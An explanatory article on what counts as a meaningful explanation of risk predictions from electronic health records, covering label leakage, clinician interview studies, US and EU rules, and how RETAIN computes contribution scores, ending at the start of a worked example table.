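# What counts as a meaningful explanation of a risk prediction made from electronic health records

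## Health records, risk scores and explanations

An electronic health record (EHR) is a digital file of a patient's time-stamped diagnoses, measurements, treatments and notes. Hospitals and clinics keep these records for daily work such as ordering drugs, checking blood results, handing patients over to the next shift and billing. The records also show how earlier patients fared, so researchers and software firms train models on them. Such a model uses a patient's record to produce a risk prediction, which is an estimate of the probability that a stated event will happen to that patient within a stated period. The event might be death, heart failure or sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Many models also come with an explanation for clinicians, usually a short list of the entries that raised or lowered the estimate.

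### What a record holds

Much of the research uses MIMIC, a series of public databases of de-identified patient records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. In *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, Mazza, Neri and colleagues (2026) reviewed 75 studies of sepsis models for intensive care and found that 69 used MIMIC data.

*MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) describes the fourth database in the MIMIC series, which then covered admissions from 2008 to 2019. The laboratory supplies results on blood and other specimens. Doctors enter orders for drugs, scans and consultations, and a separate log shows which drugs the nurses gave. Intensive care staff chart vital signs, infusions and fluid output at the bedside. The free text consists of discharge summaries and radiology reports.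 Trained coders add the diagnoses last. They read the signed notes and assign each hospital stay up to 39 codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD) so that the hospital can bill for it.

Health records still fall well short of a full picture of the patient. Albu, Gao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation* that nobody measures everything all the time. Nurses and doctors also often know a little more than they type in. The choice of tests depends on how ill the patient is and on the hospital's procedures, so whether and when someone ordered a test carries information apart from the result. This is called informative observation. For example, a doctor who orders an extra blood test at three in the morning is probably worried about the patient.

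### How an entry gets its time

A blood test has at least two times, the moment when a nurse draws the blood and the moment when the result reaches the record. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EHR2Trace*, a system for converting hospital records into a form that models can use, store both. One of their examples is a real MIMIC-IV patient whose blood went off for a thyroid test about 40 hours after admission. The result became available at hour 48. A model that computes this patient's risk at hour 44 has no business using it, although the specimen carries an earlier time. The moment at which the model computes the risk is the prediction time, here written τ, and the rule of Yang and colleagues is that an entry may count only if

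event time ≤ τ and availability time ≤ τ.

In a 100-patient sample of MIMIC-IV, 71% of timed entries became available after the event they recorded. Many hospital extracts, however, don't include availability times. The same group had to assume them for 99.8% of the timed entries in a Colorado dataset it converted, so those entries have no recorded availability time to check against the rule.

A doctor orders a drug, the pharmacy dispenses it and a nurse gives it, all at different times, and a patient may never receive a drug that the record shows as ordered. Anyone who reads "noradrenaline" in a list of reasons for a high risk would want to know which of those events the model used as input.

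Diagnosis codes are the worst source of label leakage, because coders finalize them only after the patient has gone home or died. *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* (Ramadan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient who arrives with unspecified abdominal pain, is found to have appendicitis, develops septic shock and dies after a cardiac arrest. Only the abdominal pain is known on arrival, but a model trained on the final codes also receives the codes for appendicitis, septic shock and cardiac arrest.

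In one study, models trained to predict death in hospital using only the codes from the same stay reached an AUROC of about 0.97. (AUROC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who had the event than to a random patient who did not; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) The codes for brain death and palliative care were among the strongest predictors. An explanation of such a model could be entirely accurate but useless. Using these codes is a mistake, but 37 of 92 published MIMIC studies that predicted an outcome within the same admission did so.

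Yang and colleagues tested models that predict, six hours into a hospital stay, whether the patient will die during the stay or just after it. A model trained on backdated diagnoses scored 0.965 on backdated test records but 0.642 on records limited to what was available at the time of prediction. A model trained on records filtered in the same way scored 0.829 on the filtered test. Ramadan and colleagues advise developers to fix the prediction time in advance and then check whether each variable is actually available by then.

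### From entries to a model's input

The example from here on is an invented 67-year-old patient in intensive care. Lactate builds up in the blood when tissues run short of oxygen, and normally stays below about 2 mmol/L. This patient's lactate was 1.8 at hour 6, 2.4 at hour 30 and 4.1 at hour 46. Systolic blood pressure, the higher of the two usual readings, has been falling. At hour 44 the team started noradrenaline, a drug that narrows blood vessels to raise blood pressure. The laboratory has measured creatinine, a marker of kidney function, only once. At hour 48 a model predicts a 35% risk that the patient will die during the hospital stay.

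Developers usually give such a record to a model as a table, with a row for each variable and a column for each time step. With hourly steps, this patient's table has 48 columns. The lactate row has three filled cells and 45 empty ones, and the creatinine row has a single number. The noradrenaline row can hold zeros that change to ones at hour 44, or it can hold doses. Monitors take many blood pressure readings an hour, so the developer must reduce them to one value, perhaps the mean or the lowest. The developer must also decide what to do with the empty cells. None of these choices appears in the record, yet each affects what an explanation can refer to. For example, if the table keeps only the highest lactate of the two days, no explanation method can show that lactate was rising.

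Other models take the entries as a sequence instead of a table. *X-FEMR* (Huang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) represents each event as a medical code, a number if there is one, a text field and a timestamp, and gives the model the events before the prediction time in order. The patients had about 2,400 events each on average, and some had nearly 8,000. A sequence keeps the exact times and avoids most of a table's empty cells, but an explanation then has to pick a handful of entries out of thousands.

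### Risk predictions and the models behind them

In symbols, the model estimates

P(event between τ and τ + h, given the entries available by τ),

where h is the period in question. For the invented patient, h runs to the end of the hospital stay. If the model is well calibrated, about 35 of every 100 patients who get a score of 35% will die. Developers do not always check this: Mazza and colleagues found some assessment of calibration in 38 of their 75 studies. Prediction also differs from diagnosis, where the disease is usually already present and the model helps to detect it, a distinction that Mesinovic, Watkinson and Zhu (2023), in *Explainable AI for Clinical Risk Prediction*, draw at the outset.

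Research on these models mostly covers two settings. The first is hospitals, especially intensive care, where data arrive hourly or faster. Some models predict once per stay, for instance 24 hours after admission. Others run again on a schedule or whenever a new laboratory result comes in, so the same patient gets several scores, each with its own prediction time and potentially its own explanation.

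Wang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Recent Advances in Predictive Modeling with Electronic Health Records*, represent an outpatient record as a list of pairs, (V₁, t₁) to (V_T, t_T), where each V is everything recorded at one visit (codes, drugs, perhaps a note or an image) and each t is the visit's date. The model then predicts an event some months or a year after the last visit. Visits may be days or years apart, and Hama, Alsaleh and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Patient Outcome Prediction Through Deep Learning With Sequential Diagnosis Codes*, note that these gaps carry information about how fast a disease is progressing. In the 84 studies they reviewed, the most common prediction targets were next-visit diagnoses, heart failure and death.

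Four families of model do most of the work:

- Logistic regression multiplies each variable by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability.
- Boosted trees add together many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors that the earlier ones left.
- Recurrent networks go through the record in time order and carry a running summary from one step to the next.
- Transformers weigh every entry against every other, through a mechanism called attention, and can link entries that lie far apart in time.

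Most intensive care studies use boosted trees as their main model. Mazza and colleagues, who searched up to April 2026, found this in 44 of 75 studies, while 12 used random forests or other tree ensembles and six used deep learning, a category that includes recurrent networks and transformers. *Prediction Models for In-Hospital Delirium Using Routinely Collected Electronic Health Record Data*, a 2026 review of 29 studies, likewise describes tree ensembles as common and deep learning as concentrated in intensive care or very large datasets. For sequences of visits, Hama and colleagues counted recurrent networks in 47 of their 84 studies and transformers in 22, but they included only deep learning studies and their search ended in May 2023, so these counts don't show how often people use simpler models on the same data.

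The models used on the wards have tended to be simpler still. *Clinical Implementation of Predictive Models Embedded within Electronic Health Record Systems* (Lee, Shah and colleagues, 2020) covers 44 studies, published up to mid-2019, of models in clinical use. Of the 30 studies whose teams built or adapted their own models, 17 used regression, three used machine learning and ten gave no method. Half of the 44 studies put the score on a dashboard or another passive display, and 18 interrupted the clinician with an alert. These figures are old, but the way a score is shown also affects what kind of explanation is useful, because a doctor interrupted by an alert is unlikely to study a chart of 30 variables over 48 hours.

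### What an explanation is

The basic unit of explanation is the contribution score, a signed number for how much one entry at one time raised or lowered the predicted risk, according to a given method. If the lactate result at hour 46 had a score of +0.08, the method would attribute an increase of eight percentage points in the predicted risk to that result. Another method might well give the same result a different score for the same prediction.

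Most scores come from post hoc explanation, in which a separate method computes them after the model has made its prediction. SHAP is the best-known method. Researchers sometimes apply such methods to a copy of the model. To explain a large transformer trained on 2.57 million patient records, Huang and colleagues trained a second transformer to imitate its outputs and applied SHAP to the second one. The scores therefore describe the large model only as accurately as the second one imitates it. A self-explaining model produces the explanation together with the prediction, from its own parts. Logistic regression is the simplest case, where each score is a variable's weight times its value. RETAIN, a recurrent network whose attention weights also serve as its explanation, is an early deep learning example.

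An explanation of one prediction also differs from a description of the whole model, and the literature offers far more of the latter. Mazza and colleagues found some explainability method in 64 of 75 studies, most often SHAP, but the output was usually a ranking of variables across all patients. Lactate is among the variables these rankings highlight most often. For the invented patient, the normal lactate of 1.8 at hour 6 may have lowered the predicted risk and the 4.1 at hour 46 probably raised it, but a ranking for the whole cohort shows neither effect. A doctor at the bedside needs each variable's score for that patient at that hour.

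Authors use "interpretability" and "explainability" loosely and often interchangeably, as Mesinovic and colleagues observe, so it helps to ask about narrower properties.

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation accurately describes what the model used. If the 35% prediction depends almost entirely on the start of noradrenaline at hour 44, but the list puts lactate first, the list is unfaithful even if it looks sensible.

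Plausibility is the degree to which an explanation looks right to a clinician, whether or not it is true. The lactate list is highly plausible, since any intensive care doctor would worry about a lactate of 4.1. An explanation can also be faithful to the model but implausible. In one of the models that Ramadan and colleagues trained, the code for a superficial injury to the cornea ranked 17th in importance for predicting death. They suspect that clinicians document such a minor injury mainly when the patient is otherwise stable, so the code signals a low risk. Most doctors who saw this code listed in an explanation would take it for a bug.

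Actionability is the degree to which a clinician can learn from an explanation what to check or do next. An explanation that cites "age 67" may be faithful and plausible, but a clinician can't change the patient's age. A rise in lactate from 2.4 to 4.1 gives the clinician a reason to repeat the test and look for the cause.

Researchers can easily measure one of these properties and claim another. Huang and colleagues score their explanations by the share of SHAP-selected entries that belong to a set of clinically accepted predictors, and they report a ratio of 0.3. This ratio measures plausibility, so even a value of 1 would not show whether the large transformer had used those entries.

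At hour 48, the doctor sees a risk of 35% and, perhaps, the words "lactate, systolic pressure, noradrenaline" under it. What would make that explanation useful to her? If somebody had tampered with a few values in the record beforehand so that the risk or the list came out differently, what would count as success?

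## What clinicians ask of an explanation and what regulators require

Researchers had been building explanation methods for years when Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues published *What Clinicians Want* (2019), but the team knew of no earlier study that had asked doctors and nurses in hospitals what they would do with the explanations. The team interviewed ten clinicians at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto, six from intensive care and four from the emergency department, for 45 to 60 minutes each. Five had completed their specialist training and five were still in it.

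### The Toronto interviews

None of the ten clinicians had a working tool in front of them. The intensive care staff imagined a model that uses vital signs to update the probability of a cardiac arrest in the next few minutes, and sounds an alarm for a patient they had not thought was at risk of one. The emergency staff imagined a triage score that puts a patient who looks well into the high-risk group. People most want an explanation when they disagree with the model, as in both these cases, but the answers are therefore less informative about the many scores that surprise nobody.

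The clinicians most wanted to know which variables were behind an individual patient's score, so that they could compare them with their own judgment. All of them thought this essential for deciding whether to order more tests, go back to the bedside or intervene. One junior intensive care doctor said that a score without an explanation would still have some influence on the decision, but less than a score the doctor understood.

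The clinicians also wanted to know how certain each prediction was. Good average accuracy did not satisfy them, and some suggested that the system should alert them only when a prediction was very certain, because they already had too many alarms. A 35% risk expresses uncertainty about the patient, but it doesn't show how much the 35% itself would change if the developer had trained the model on other data, or if someone filled the gaps in the record. Tonekaboni and colleagues distinguish these two kinds of uncertainty, one from the model and the other from noisy or missing data.

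Clinicians' views on being shown similar patients depended on how much time they had. Someone working out a difficult diagnosis might well want to see earlier cases, and some clinicians were curious about what their colleagues had done and how those cases had turned out. Clinicians in intensive care and the emergency department had no time for this. "Similar" was also hard to define, since two patients can reach the same outcome in very different ways.

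The clinicians also asked to know the limits of the model's information, such as a part of the patient's history it had not used. They did not expect perfect predictions, and would accept a less accurate model as long as they could see when and why it did badly.

The intensive care staff wanted to see the change in the patient that had led to the prediction. For the invented patient, "lactate up from 2.4 to 4.1 in 16 hours" is therefore a better explanation than "lactate 4.1". In 2019, the researchers found few methods that could produce explanations showing such changes. They named RETAIN as one candidate but warned that explanations taken from attention weights can be inconsistent.

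The paper goes on to propose criteria for judging an explanation. It should suit the setting, so it should leave out age, however heavily the model weighs it, if the team would do the same for a patient of any age. It should lead to some action, which can be as small as going to look at the patient. It should also be consistent. Part of consistency is that when the prediction changes, the explanation visibly changes too. If f(x) is the predicted risk for record x and E(x) is the explanation, then

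f(x) ≠ f(x′) should imply E(x) ≠ E(x′).

A short list of names can easily fail this. Suppose the model had given the invented patient a risk of 20% at hour 45 and listed "lactate, systolic pressure, noradrenaline" underneath. At hour 48 the risk is 35% and the list is the same. The new lactate result may account for the whole rise, but the doctor can't see that from the list. A list with values, times and signed scores would do better.

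Consistency also means that the explanation should change only for clinical reasons, not because the developer chose a different design. Someone who tampers with a record so that the list changes while the patient's condition stays the same also violates this requirement.

The study interviewed ten clinicians at one children's hospital, which is a small basis for general rules. The researchers chose clinicians who already knew about machine learning tools, and most of those clinicians followed or took part in research on them. The researchers reported that no new themes were appearing by the tenth interview, but that shows only that this group had little to add. Nobody used an explanation to make a decision, so the study records what clinicians expected to find helpful.

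Clinicians have also had much more contact with these tools since then. *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, a 2026 user study, cites an American Medical Association survey in which about 66% of physicians were using some form of machine learning in their practice by late 2024.

### Later interviews

Röber, Goedhart and Birbil (2025), in *Clinicians’ Voice*, spoke to 11 clinicians in the Netherlands for about half an hour each. Their fields ranged from general practice to surgery and obstetrics, which makes the group more varied than the one in Toronto. Each interviewee saw a toy example with different kinds of explanation:

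- contribution scores from SHAP, drawn as a bar chart
- a counterfactual, which is the smallest change to the patient's data that would change the prediction
- a model made of short weighted rules, so that the reader can follow the prediction itself

The group tended to prefer the bar chart because they could read it at a glance. They said they already knew this kind of chart, which may be part of the reason. Some distrusted its simplicity, and one called it "not believable" for a complex decision. Röber and colleagues take this worry seriously, since it is unclear why a hospital would need a complicated model if a few bars accounted for the prediction. They also worry that a doctor may stop looking when a simple chart matches what she already thought.

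A counterfactual for the invented patient might read "with a lactate of 2.0, the predicted risk would be 22%". The Dutch clinicians thought this kind of explanation could give more insight, but they saw problems with it. A change that lowers the prediction does not necessarily help the patient. One interviewee objected that a counterfactual describes some other patient, and that there are endless other patients to choose from. Rules gave interviewees a sense of control and something concrete to base a decision on, although two pointed out that a long set of rules is too much to read on the spot.

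As in Toronto, people asked how certain the prediction was. About half also wanted to know about the model's background, such as the data behind it and how the developers had validated it. A third of them said they would simply trust a device once it had passed testing and certification, much as they trust laboratory equipment. One interviewee added that a doctor can trust a device and still feel uneasy about answering for a decision that was not her own idea.

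The researchers point out that the volunteers probably had stronger views on AI than most of their colleagues. The volunteers, too, were reacting to a toy example.

Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2025), in *Do explanations of AI-generated alerts matter?*, gave 14 clinical experts scenarios to work through. The experts valued explanations most in complex or unfamiliar cases, and wanted them to be clear, plausible and actionable. It is a little alarming that they did not much mind when different explanation methods gave different reasons for the same alert, provided that the alert was accurate.

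This makes sense for busy clinicians, because an accurate alert is most of what they need. But their satisfaction with an explanation can't show whether it is faithful to the model, because a doctor may find two conflicting lists equally sensible.

Mingels and Penders (2026), in *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, revisited 2024 interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians cared less about technical transparency than about guidance on how to use and act on the output in their existing work. The AI experts put more emphasis on technical characteristics and performance figures. Clinicians' needs varied with their role and situation, and they developed a practical sense of a system by trying it out. They reported little legal or organizational support for dealing with errors.

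This analysis reuses interviews from an earlier study of information needs, so it can't show how common these attitudes are. Its results do fit the Toronto finding that clinicians kept using a tool if its predictions had repeatedly been right about their own patients.

The Toronto clinicians wanted predictions and reasons that agreed with established medicine and with what they saw in the patient, while the clinicians in the Dutch reanalysis valued new insights. An explanation that only repeats what a doctor knows adds nothing, but a surprising one may look like a mistake. In one model, for example, the code for a superficial eye injury signaled a low risk of death. The doctor would need a way to tell whether such a link is a discovery or a quirk of the data, and none of the explanation types in these interviews provides one.

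Patients may want different explanations than clinicians do. *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a news report from November, describes a study using clinical scenarios in which physicians and people standing in for patients both valued explanations of causes and mechanisms. The stand-ins were significantly more satisfied with counterfactuals than the physicians were. Because the stand-ins were not ill, this is at most a hint about what real patients prefer.

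The four interview studies included 43 clinicians in total, too few for percentages to mean much. But clinicians from different hospitals and specialties repeatedly asked for the individual patient's variables, some measure of certainty, and help with what to do next.

### Explanations for a particular task

If needs vary this much, the question "is this model explainable?" is incomplete. *A mental models approach for defining explainable artificial intelligence* (Merry, Riddle and Warren, 2021) requires the question to be asked for a particular purpose, audience and language, which can be a chart. The paper defines a good explanation as one that expresses the model accurately, in a language the audience understands, and helps to achieve the purpose.

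They use logistic regression as their test case because many researchers call it inherently explainable. A statistician can easily understand the formula for heart disease risk, but a patient who wants to know how to lower his risk would probably need his doctor to explain it. If the formula had 10,000 terms, the statistician couldn't understand it either.

Merry and colleagues call an expression of a model accurate if someone could use it to reproduce the model's results. Their example is a set of charts in a New Zealand handbook for general practitioners. The doctor finds the patient's age, sex, smoking status, blood pressure and cholesterol on a colored grid and reads off the model's result as a coarse band of heart disease risk, such as 2.5–5%. Nobody could work out a predicted risk of 35% from the usual short list of factors, such as "lactate, systolic pressure, noradrenaline". By this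 definition the list is not a good explanation of the model, though it may still be a useful comment on one prediction.

At hour 48 several people might open the invented patient's record, each with a different job to do.

A nurse sees the alert first and wants to know whether it is real. The values and their times help her because she can check whether the arterial line was working properly when the systolic pressure fell, and whether the blood sample with the lactate of 4.1 sat too long before the laboratory analyzed it, which can raise the value. It makes no difference to her whether lactate contributed eight percentage points or five.

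The intensivist has to choose the next step. She started the noradrenaline herself, so that entry, a third of the list, gives her no new information. It could even mislead her, because a positive contribution score for noradrenaline does not mean that stopping the drug would lower the patient's risk of death. The score probably reflects a higher death rate among patients who need the drug, which is expected because it is given to people in shock.

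CHAI's *Causality in Explainable AI* describes a similar mistake. An AI system flags a risk of sepsis, and an explanation tool ranks low blood pressure as the top contributor. A contribution score cannot establish whether sepsis made the blood pressure drop, but the doctor is tempted to conclude that it did. The temptation is strong because, as *Explainable AI in healthcare* points out, the explanations that many users find relevant are causal.

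A note that the record holds only one creatinine result might help the intensivist more, because she can order another. But a 35% risk of death does not indicate any particular treatment, and a better explanation won't change that. A prediction of kidney failure within the next day would give her more to act on, even with a worse explanation, because it relates more directly to a decision.

A pharmacist reviewing the drug chart wants to know whether "noradrenaline" in the explanation means the drug was ordered or given. He also wants to know about kidney function, because many drugs leave the body through the kidneys and he may need to lower their doses. But if creatinine hardly affects this model's estimate, a faithful explanation will leave it out and won't help him adjust doses. For that he needs the creatinine result itself and perhaps a different model.

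Later the intensivist phones a colleague to justify moving the patient to a larger hospital. The clinicians in Toronto mostly thought of an explanation as a way to justify their decisions to patients and colleagues. *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support* (2025) turned contribution scores and counterfactuals into written arguments and asked eight medical experts whether they would use such explanations to justify a decision to a colleague.

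*Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025) starts from the fact that physicians order extra tests and refer patients to specialists partly to protect themselves against negligence claims. The note about the single creatinine result could therefore lead a doctor to repeat the test because the patient may need it, or because she may not want to explain in court why she ignored the note.

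Justification also exposes a weakness in judging explanations only by how well they serve a task. A plausible list of factors can be very persuasive to a colleague even if the model used entirely different ones, so an invented list could pass by that standard. The definition by Merry and colleagues avoids this problem by requiring accuracy as well as usefulness. An explanation can be adapted to the task by changing which facts about the prediction it shows, how many, and in what form, as long as they are accurate.

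Setting a separate standard for every audience and purpose may leave researchers without a common measure for comparing methods. Merry and colleagues accept this drawback. They would rather have developers talk to the intended users and evaluate the explanation where it will be used, for instance in a trial of whether patients do better.

### The case against requiring explanations

If a model has performed well in proper tests, perhaps nobody needs an explanation of its predictions. The best-known version of this argument is *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), by Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam.

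Some critics of post hoc explanations would rather see models thoroughly validated, including at other hospitals. They argue that a post hoc method only approximates a complicated model. Its description may be reasonable on average, but a doctor can't tell whether it is right for the patient in front of her. Even a correct explanation shows only which data mattered, and she has to work out for herself whether the model used them sensibly. People tend to assume whatever reasoning makes the prediction look good, so explanations can create unwarranted confidence. Medicine already relies on validation in this way to some extent, since doctors have prescribed paracetamol for decades without fully knowing how it works.

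Some evidence supports this. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, a 2025 study of explanations for hospitalization predictions, mentions a "white box paradox", in which persuasive explanations produce unwarranted trust even when the advice is wrong. The effect may depend on the reader. In an experiment reported in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, persuasive explanations of wrong AI advice about skin images misled lay people but not physicians. The Dutch clinicians who said they would trust any certified device also, in effect, agree with Ghassemi and colleagues.

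The comparison with drugs is weaker than it sounds, though. A drug trial measures what happens to patients who take the drug, but most validation of a risk model measures whether its predictions come true, not whether patients do better when doctors see those predictions. A model's input data also depend on local habits, such as how often a ward measures lactate, whereas a tablet is the same in every hospital.

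An explanation can also reveal faults that validation misses. A model that predicts death from final diagnosis codes can pass validation if the test data have the same fault, but a list of its main predictors, with brain death near the top, would expose it. This example is compatible with the view of Ghassemi and colleagues, who think explanations are useful to developers and auditors examining a model's general behavior. They object to using explanations at the bedside to decide whether to believe a single prediction.

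But average performance is least helpful at the bedside. As Tonekaboni and colleagues note, a model that does acceptably overall can be badly wrong about individuals. Suppose someone had typed the invented patient's lactate as 41 instead of 4.1. No validation study would catch that error, but a nurse who saw the value next to the risk score would spot it immediately.

For this, she would only need to see what went into the model, not a contribution score. A hospital can also provide much of what clinicians asked for in the interviews without SHAP or any other explanation method. It can show the measured values and their times, the missing tests, the training population and the model's record on similar patients. Ghassemi and colleagues' argument applies only to the narrower claim that a doctor should trust or distrust a prediction because of the reasons listed under it. For that claim to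 hold, the list must at least be faithful to the model.

Röber and colleagues conclude that hospitals should use a model whose workings people can follow unless a complex one is clearly better. This removes the need for an approximate explanation, but only where a simple model predicts well enough. According to the Toronto paper, nobody has settled how much loss of accuracy is acceptable, especially if it falls on particular patients.

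### Rules in the United States

American law has a test similar to the clinicians' own. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some decision support software from the definition of a medical device, so developers can sell it without permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). One condition is that the software must enable health professionals to "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on it when making decisions about a patient. Another is that it must not analyze medical images or signals such as a continuous heart tracing. Software that fails a condition can still be sold, but the FDA may regulate it as a device.

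The FDA explained how it interprets the test in guidance issued in 2022 and revised in January 2026. The guidance is not binding, but developers take it seriously. It recommends that they describe in plain language the software's purpose, its intended patients, its inputs, the logic of the algorithm and the evidence from validation. It also recommends that they tell the clinician about missing or unexpected values in the patient's data, which is almost exactly what the doctors in Toronto had asked for.

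The list "lactate, systolic pressure, noradrenaline" is probably not enough of an explanation on its own. The intensivist can see from it that the patient is very ill, but she can't review how these entries lead to a predicted risk of 35% rather than 15%. To do that, she would need to know something about the model and how it performs on patients like this one.

The exemption does not cover time-critical software, because the FDA reasons that people under time pressure are more likely to accept a computer's suggestion without weighing other information. The hypothetical cardiac arrest alarm in the Toronto interviews would therefore count as a device, however good its explanation. An estimate of the risk of death over a whole hospital stay leaves more time for review, but it would still have to meet the other conditions for the exemption.

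The 2026 revision is more lenient in at least one respect. When only one recommendation is clinically appropriate, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules just because the software offers only one.

The federal health IT office separately certifies EHR software, and hospitals have financial reasons to use certified products. Since January 2025, the office's 2024 rule, HTI-1, has required developers of certified systems to give users access to 31 pieces of information about each predictive tool they supply. These "source attributes" include the tool's purpose, uses to avoid, input variables, validation results and the steps the developer took to make the tool fair.

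All 31 items describe the model in general, so a hospital could have every one and still not know why this patient's risk is 35%. The items do cover the questions that about half of the Dutch interviewees raised about a model's background. In December 2025 the same office proposed a rule, HTI-5, that would drop the source attribute requirements as part of a large cut in certification rules. A hospital should check whether the 2024 wording still applies before relying on it.

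### Rules in the European Union

The EU's AI Act places most of its requirements on "high-risk" systems, which include many clinical risk models because they are medical devices that an outside body must assess. Under Article 13, such a system must be transparent enough for the hospital to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The developer must supply instructions that cover accuracy, known risks and, "where applicable", information that helps to explain the output. Article 14 requires that the people who oversee the system be able to understand its limits, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, and disregard its output.

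*Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* interprets the EU AI Act as requiring any AI system in clinical practice to explain its reasoning to users. The text of Article 13 requires less than that. It does not mention contribution scores or any other explanation method, and a developer could arguably comply by providing a well-calibrated score and good instructions.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act lets a person ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of a high-risk system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The hospital must have based the decision on the system, and the decision must significantly affect the person in a way they consider harmful. The article covers only the uses listed in Annex III, which include emergency patient triage. It does not cover a model that is high-risk only because it is a medical device.

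Given this difference, a patient placed at the back of the queue because of a triage score could invoke Article 86, but the family of the invented intensive care patient above most likely could not, even though the prediction is about whether he will live.

The EU has also delayed the high-risk rules. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the amending law took effect on July 27, 2026. It moved the duties to December 2, 2027 for Annex III uses such as triage, and to August 2, 2028 for regulated products such as medical devices. Article 86 is in a different chapter from these duties, and the original Act set it to apply from August 2, 2026. Because it covers only high-risk systems, patients may get little out of it before the other rules take effect.

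An older law, the General Data Protection Regulation, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. It mainly covers fully automated decisions, so it rarely applies to a score that a doctor weighs with other evidence. In a February 2025 case about credit scores, the EU's Court of Justice held that a company can't meet this requirement by handing over a complex formula. The court said it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result, which is essentially a counterfactual.

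## How a contribution score is computed and whether it reflects the model

A contribution score usually doesn't show how much the risk would change without a given input, although it looks like the kind of what-if explanation that the Court of Justice had in mind. For example, if noradrenaline has a score of −0.43, the risk usually wouldn't rise by a matching amount without the drug. The RETAIN model is useful for seeing why, because its scores come from a short formula that a reader can work through by hand. *RETAIN* (2016), by Choi, Bahadori and colleagues, presents the model as one that predicts as well as an ordinary recurrent network and also explains its predictions. Researchers later chose it as a target for attacks on explanations.

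### How RETAIN makes a prediction

An ordinary recurrent network combines a patient's diagnoses into a running summary, and nobody can tell which part of the final summary came from which diagnosis. Choi and colleagues kept recurrent networks but used them only to set weights. The information that the weights multiply never passes through a recurrent network.

Let x_j stand for visit j, written as a long list of zeros with a 1 for each code that someone recorded at that visit. For a patient with i visits, the model takes five steps:

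1. It turns each visit into a shorter list of numbers, called an embedding: v_j = W_emb x_j. Every code has its own column in the table W_emb, so v_j is just the sum of the columns for that visit's codes.
2. A recurrent network goes through the embeddings from the latest visit to the earliest and produces one number per visit. A softmax function converts these numbers into positive visit weights, α_1 to α_i, which add up to 1.
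3. A second recurrent network, also running backwards, produces a vector β_j for each visit. It holds one weight between −1 and 1 for each number in the embedding.
4. The model adds up the weighted embeddings: c = Σ_j α_j (β_j ⊙ v_j). The sign ⊙ means multiplying two lists number by number.
5. The risk is σ(Wc + b), where W and b are a final set of weights and a constant, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) squeezes any number into a probability.

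Choi and colleagues compare running the network backwards to a doctor reading a record from the latest visit back. The network also runs backwards so that it can revise the weights of all the old visits when a new one arrives. A network running forwards would compute the same raw weight for the first visit at every prediction time, whatever happened to the patient afterwards.

The team tested RETAIN on records from Sutter Health, an American health system. They took 3,884 patients who developed heart failure and 28,903 controls of similar age and sex, and used the diagnosis, drug and procedure codes from the 18 months before the diagnosis date. RETAIN reached an AUROC of 0.8705, compared with 0.8706 for a plain recurrent network and 0.7900 for logistic regression. The standard deviations were around 0.01, so RETAIN and the plain network performed about equally well.

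The comparison with logistic regression is harder to interpret because that model received only a count of each code over all visits. A small neural network given the same counts reached an AUC of 0.8256, so part of RETAIN's lead came from data that the simpler models did not receive. The study was also designed so that about 12% of the patients were heart failure cases, far more than in an ordinary clinic. This does not affect the AUC, but the predicted risks would need recalibrating before a doctor could read them as a patient's actual risk.

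### A score for each entry

The scores follow from the steps above with a little rearranging. Each embedding is a sum over codes, v_j = Σ_k x_jk W_emb[:,k], where W_emb[:,k] is the column for code k. Putting this into the fourth step gives

Wc = Σ_j Σ_k α_j W(β_j ⊙ W_emb[:,k]) x_jk.

Every term in this double sum belongs to one variable at one visit, so Choi and colleagues define the contribution of variable k at visit j as

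ω_jk = α_j × W(β_j ⊙ W_emb[:,k]) × x_jk.

The contributions and the constant b add up exactly to the log-odds, Wc + b. The log-odds is the logarithm of the ratio of the chance that the event happens to the chance that it doesn't. A score of 0.72 therefore adds 0.72 to the log-odds, not 72 percentage points to the risk, and its effect on the risk depends on the other entries. An absent code has x_jk = 0 and so scores zero, which means a list made this way can never include a test that nobody ordered.

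The visit weight α_j alone is a poor substitute for the full formula. Choi and colleagues note that it can identify an influential visit but can't show why the visit mattered. The weight is always positive, whereas β_j, W and the embedding can all contain negative values, so the same code can raise the predicted risk at one visit and lower it at another.

*RetainVis* (2018) describes a visual tool built on an extended version of the model. It uses the same kind of formula and adds up the scores of all codes at a visit. The sums make a long history easier to read, but large positive and negative scores can cancel out, so a visit full of important entries may look unimportant.

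The original paper's evidence that the scores make sense comes from a single heart failure patient. Old codes for skin problems contributed little, while recent codes for an irregular heartbeat, a valve disorder and narrowed coronary arteries contributed a lot. The team also reversed the order of this patient's visits and, separately, added two drugs, to see how the scores changed. A cardiologist would find the result reassuring, but it shows only that the scores are plausible, not that they reflect how the model made its prediction.

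### A worked example

A simplified model for the invented intensive care patient can show what a contribution score leaves out. It has two time steps, hours 24 to 36 and hours 36 to 48. Lactate is high in both (2.4, then 4.1), and noradrenaline appears in the second. Each embedding is a single number, 1 for high lactate and −0.6 for noradrenaline. W is 1 and b is −1. For this patient, the two networks produce α = (0.2, 0.8) and β = (0.5, 0.9).

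| Entry | α | β | Embedding | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
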